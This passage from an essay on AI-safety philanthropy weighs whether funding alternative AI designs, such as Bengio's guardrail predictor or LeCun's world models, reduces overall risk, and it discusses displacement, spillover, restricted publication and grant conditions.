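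This second reading is about the safeguard effect, k. If Anthropic's models were as risky as its competitors' and the dangers were independent, its influence would have to remove all of the competitors' risk to make up for its own, which nobody claims it does. The case for Anthropic is much better if the dangers overlap heavily, because a fourth or fifth developer of the same kind of system then adds little risk. People who disagree about Anthropic often disagree about how much the dangers overlap and how much faster everyone moved because of Anthropic.

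Neither company is a close precedent for backing a new paradigm. Anthropic built language models from the start, but OpenAI comes closer. In the mid-2010s many researchers expected agents trained in games and simulated worlds to become the leading approach, and OpenAI trained such agents itself. Its language models then drew the field in another direction because they worked better. Habryka ranked the older approach among the worst ways for AI to develop, so OpenAI may have displaced a more dangerous paradigm by accident. Companies have since brought back much of the older training.

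### Why it might still be worth doing

The 41% threshold applies to an alternative with a risk of 0.15. A guardrail that can only approve or refuse another system's actions should be much less risky. If its own risk is 0.02, it has to cut the agents' risk by only about 5%, and it doesn't have to displace anything. This is the best reason to prefer Bengio's predictor to the other alternatives, provided LawZero sells it as a guardrail. Even then, customers may respond by using more agents. If the guardrail makes each agent 40% less risky but hospitals deploy 50% more agents, total risk falls by only 10%.

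A laboratory's small size can't turn a bad grant into a good one, because it shrinks the benefit as much as the harm. Suppose the foundation's grant raises the chance that anybody builds the safer paradigm by one percentage point. The grant then adds about 0.0005 to the total risk if the chance of displacement is 20%, and removes about the same amount if it is 60%. Small size is also much less reassuring for brain-like AGI. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that the computation of a human lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, costs roughly $200,000 today and might cost $30,000 in five years. If that much computation is enough, a small laboratory could open a second frontier by itself.

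A working alternative could also help regulators. As long as nobody has a substitute, a company can say that banning a dangerous design means giving up what it does. DuPont's position on CFCs changed once it expected to have a substitute to sell. If a hospital could run its patching and scheduling with a guarded predictor, a government could require hospitals to use one, so that the alternative replaced agents instead of developing alongside them. The alternative has to come close to the agents' performance, or companies will cite the difference as a reason not to switch.

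It would help if the alternative's owner wanted such a law. LeCun promotes his design as safer, but he doesn't accept the reason for restricting the others. In a talk at Sciences Po in September, covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he rejected scenarios in which AI threatens humanity's existence and attributed Amodei's warnings partly to a superiority complex. He expects language models to fall short without a law against them. Bengio is a likelier ally because he is already campaigning for a halt.

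### Limiting the danger

A funder can reduce spillover by restricting what a laboratory publishes. It could ask the laboratory to publish all its tests, failures and safety arguments but withhold training methods that would improve any large model. The labelled dataset that seemed worth funding is a borderline case, because Bengio hopes it might make language models more accurate as well as more honest. Publishing it seems defensible, since a company can't easily gain the accuracy without using the labels that distinguish a claim from a fact.

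World-model companies already keep secrets, though not for safety. Michael Rabbat, a co-founder of AMI, said at a conference panel that the company would talk about its projects when it was ready, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. Even a firm that supplies data to such companies didn't know what they were building. This secrecy slows imitators, but it also keeps outsiders from checking claims about safety. A laboratory with a safety mission could keep its work unpublished and still show it to auditors. It couldn't do much to stop departing employees from taking its methods with them, as the founders of AMI and Anthropic did.

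Restricted publication also conflicts with displacement, because other companies can't switch to a design they aren't allowed to see. A guard avoids most of this conflict because a laboratory can run it on its own computers and sell customers its checks while keeping the training method private, which leaves competitors much less to copy.

The funder could therefore pay only for safeguards and write that into the grant. The laboratory would agree not to train the predictor on the results of its actions, not to sell a version that acts by itself, and not to transfer the model to a company that would do either. The last condition matters because World Labs agreed to join a chip company within three years of its founding. The agreement would also rule out the safe agents that Bengio hopes to build on his predictor, so he might turn the money down.

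OpenAI's 2018 charter tried to limit the race by promising that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building general AI first. OpenAI isn't known to have invoked the clause, and its own leaders decide whether a rival qualifies. A grant agreement lets an outside funder judge whether its conditions have been met, at least until the laboratory no longer needs the money. The foundation could pay in stages and stop if the laboratory began building agents, or if its guard failed to reduce harm in tests designed by somebody else.
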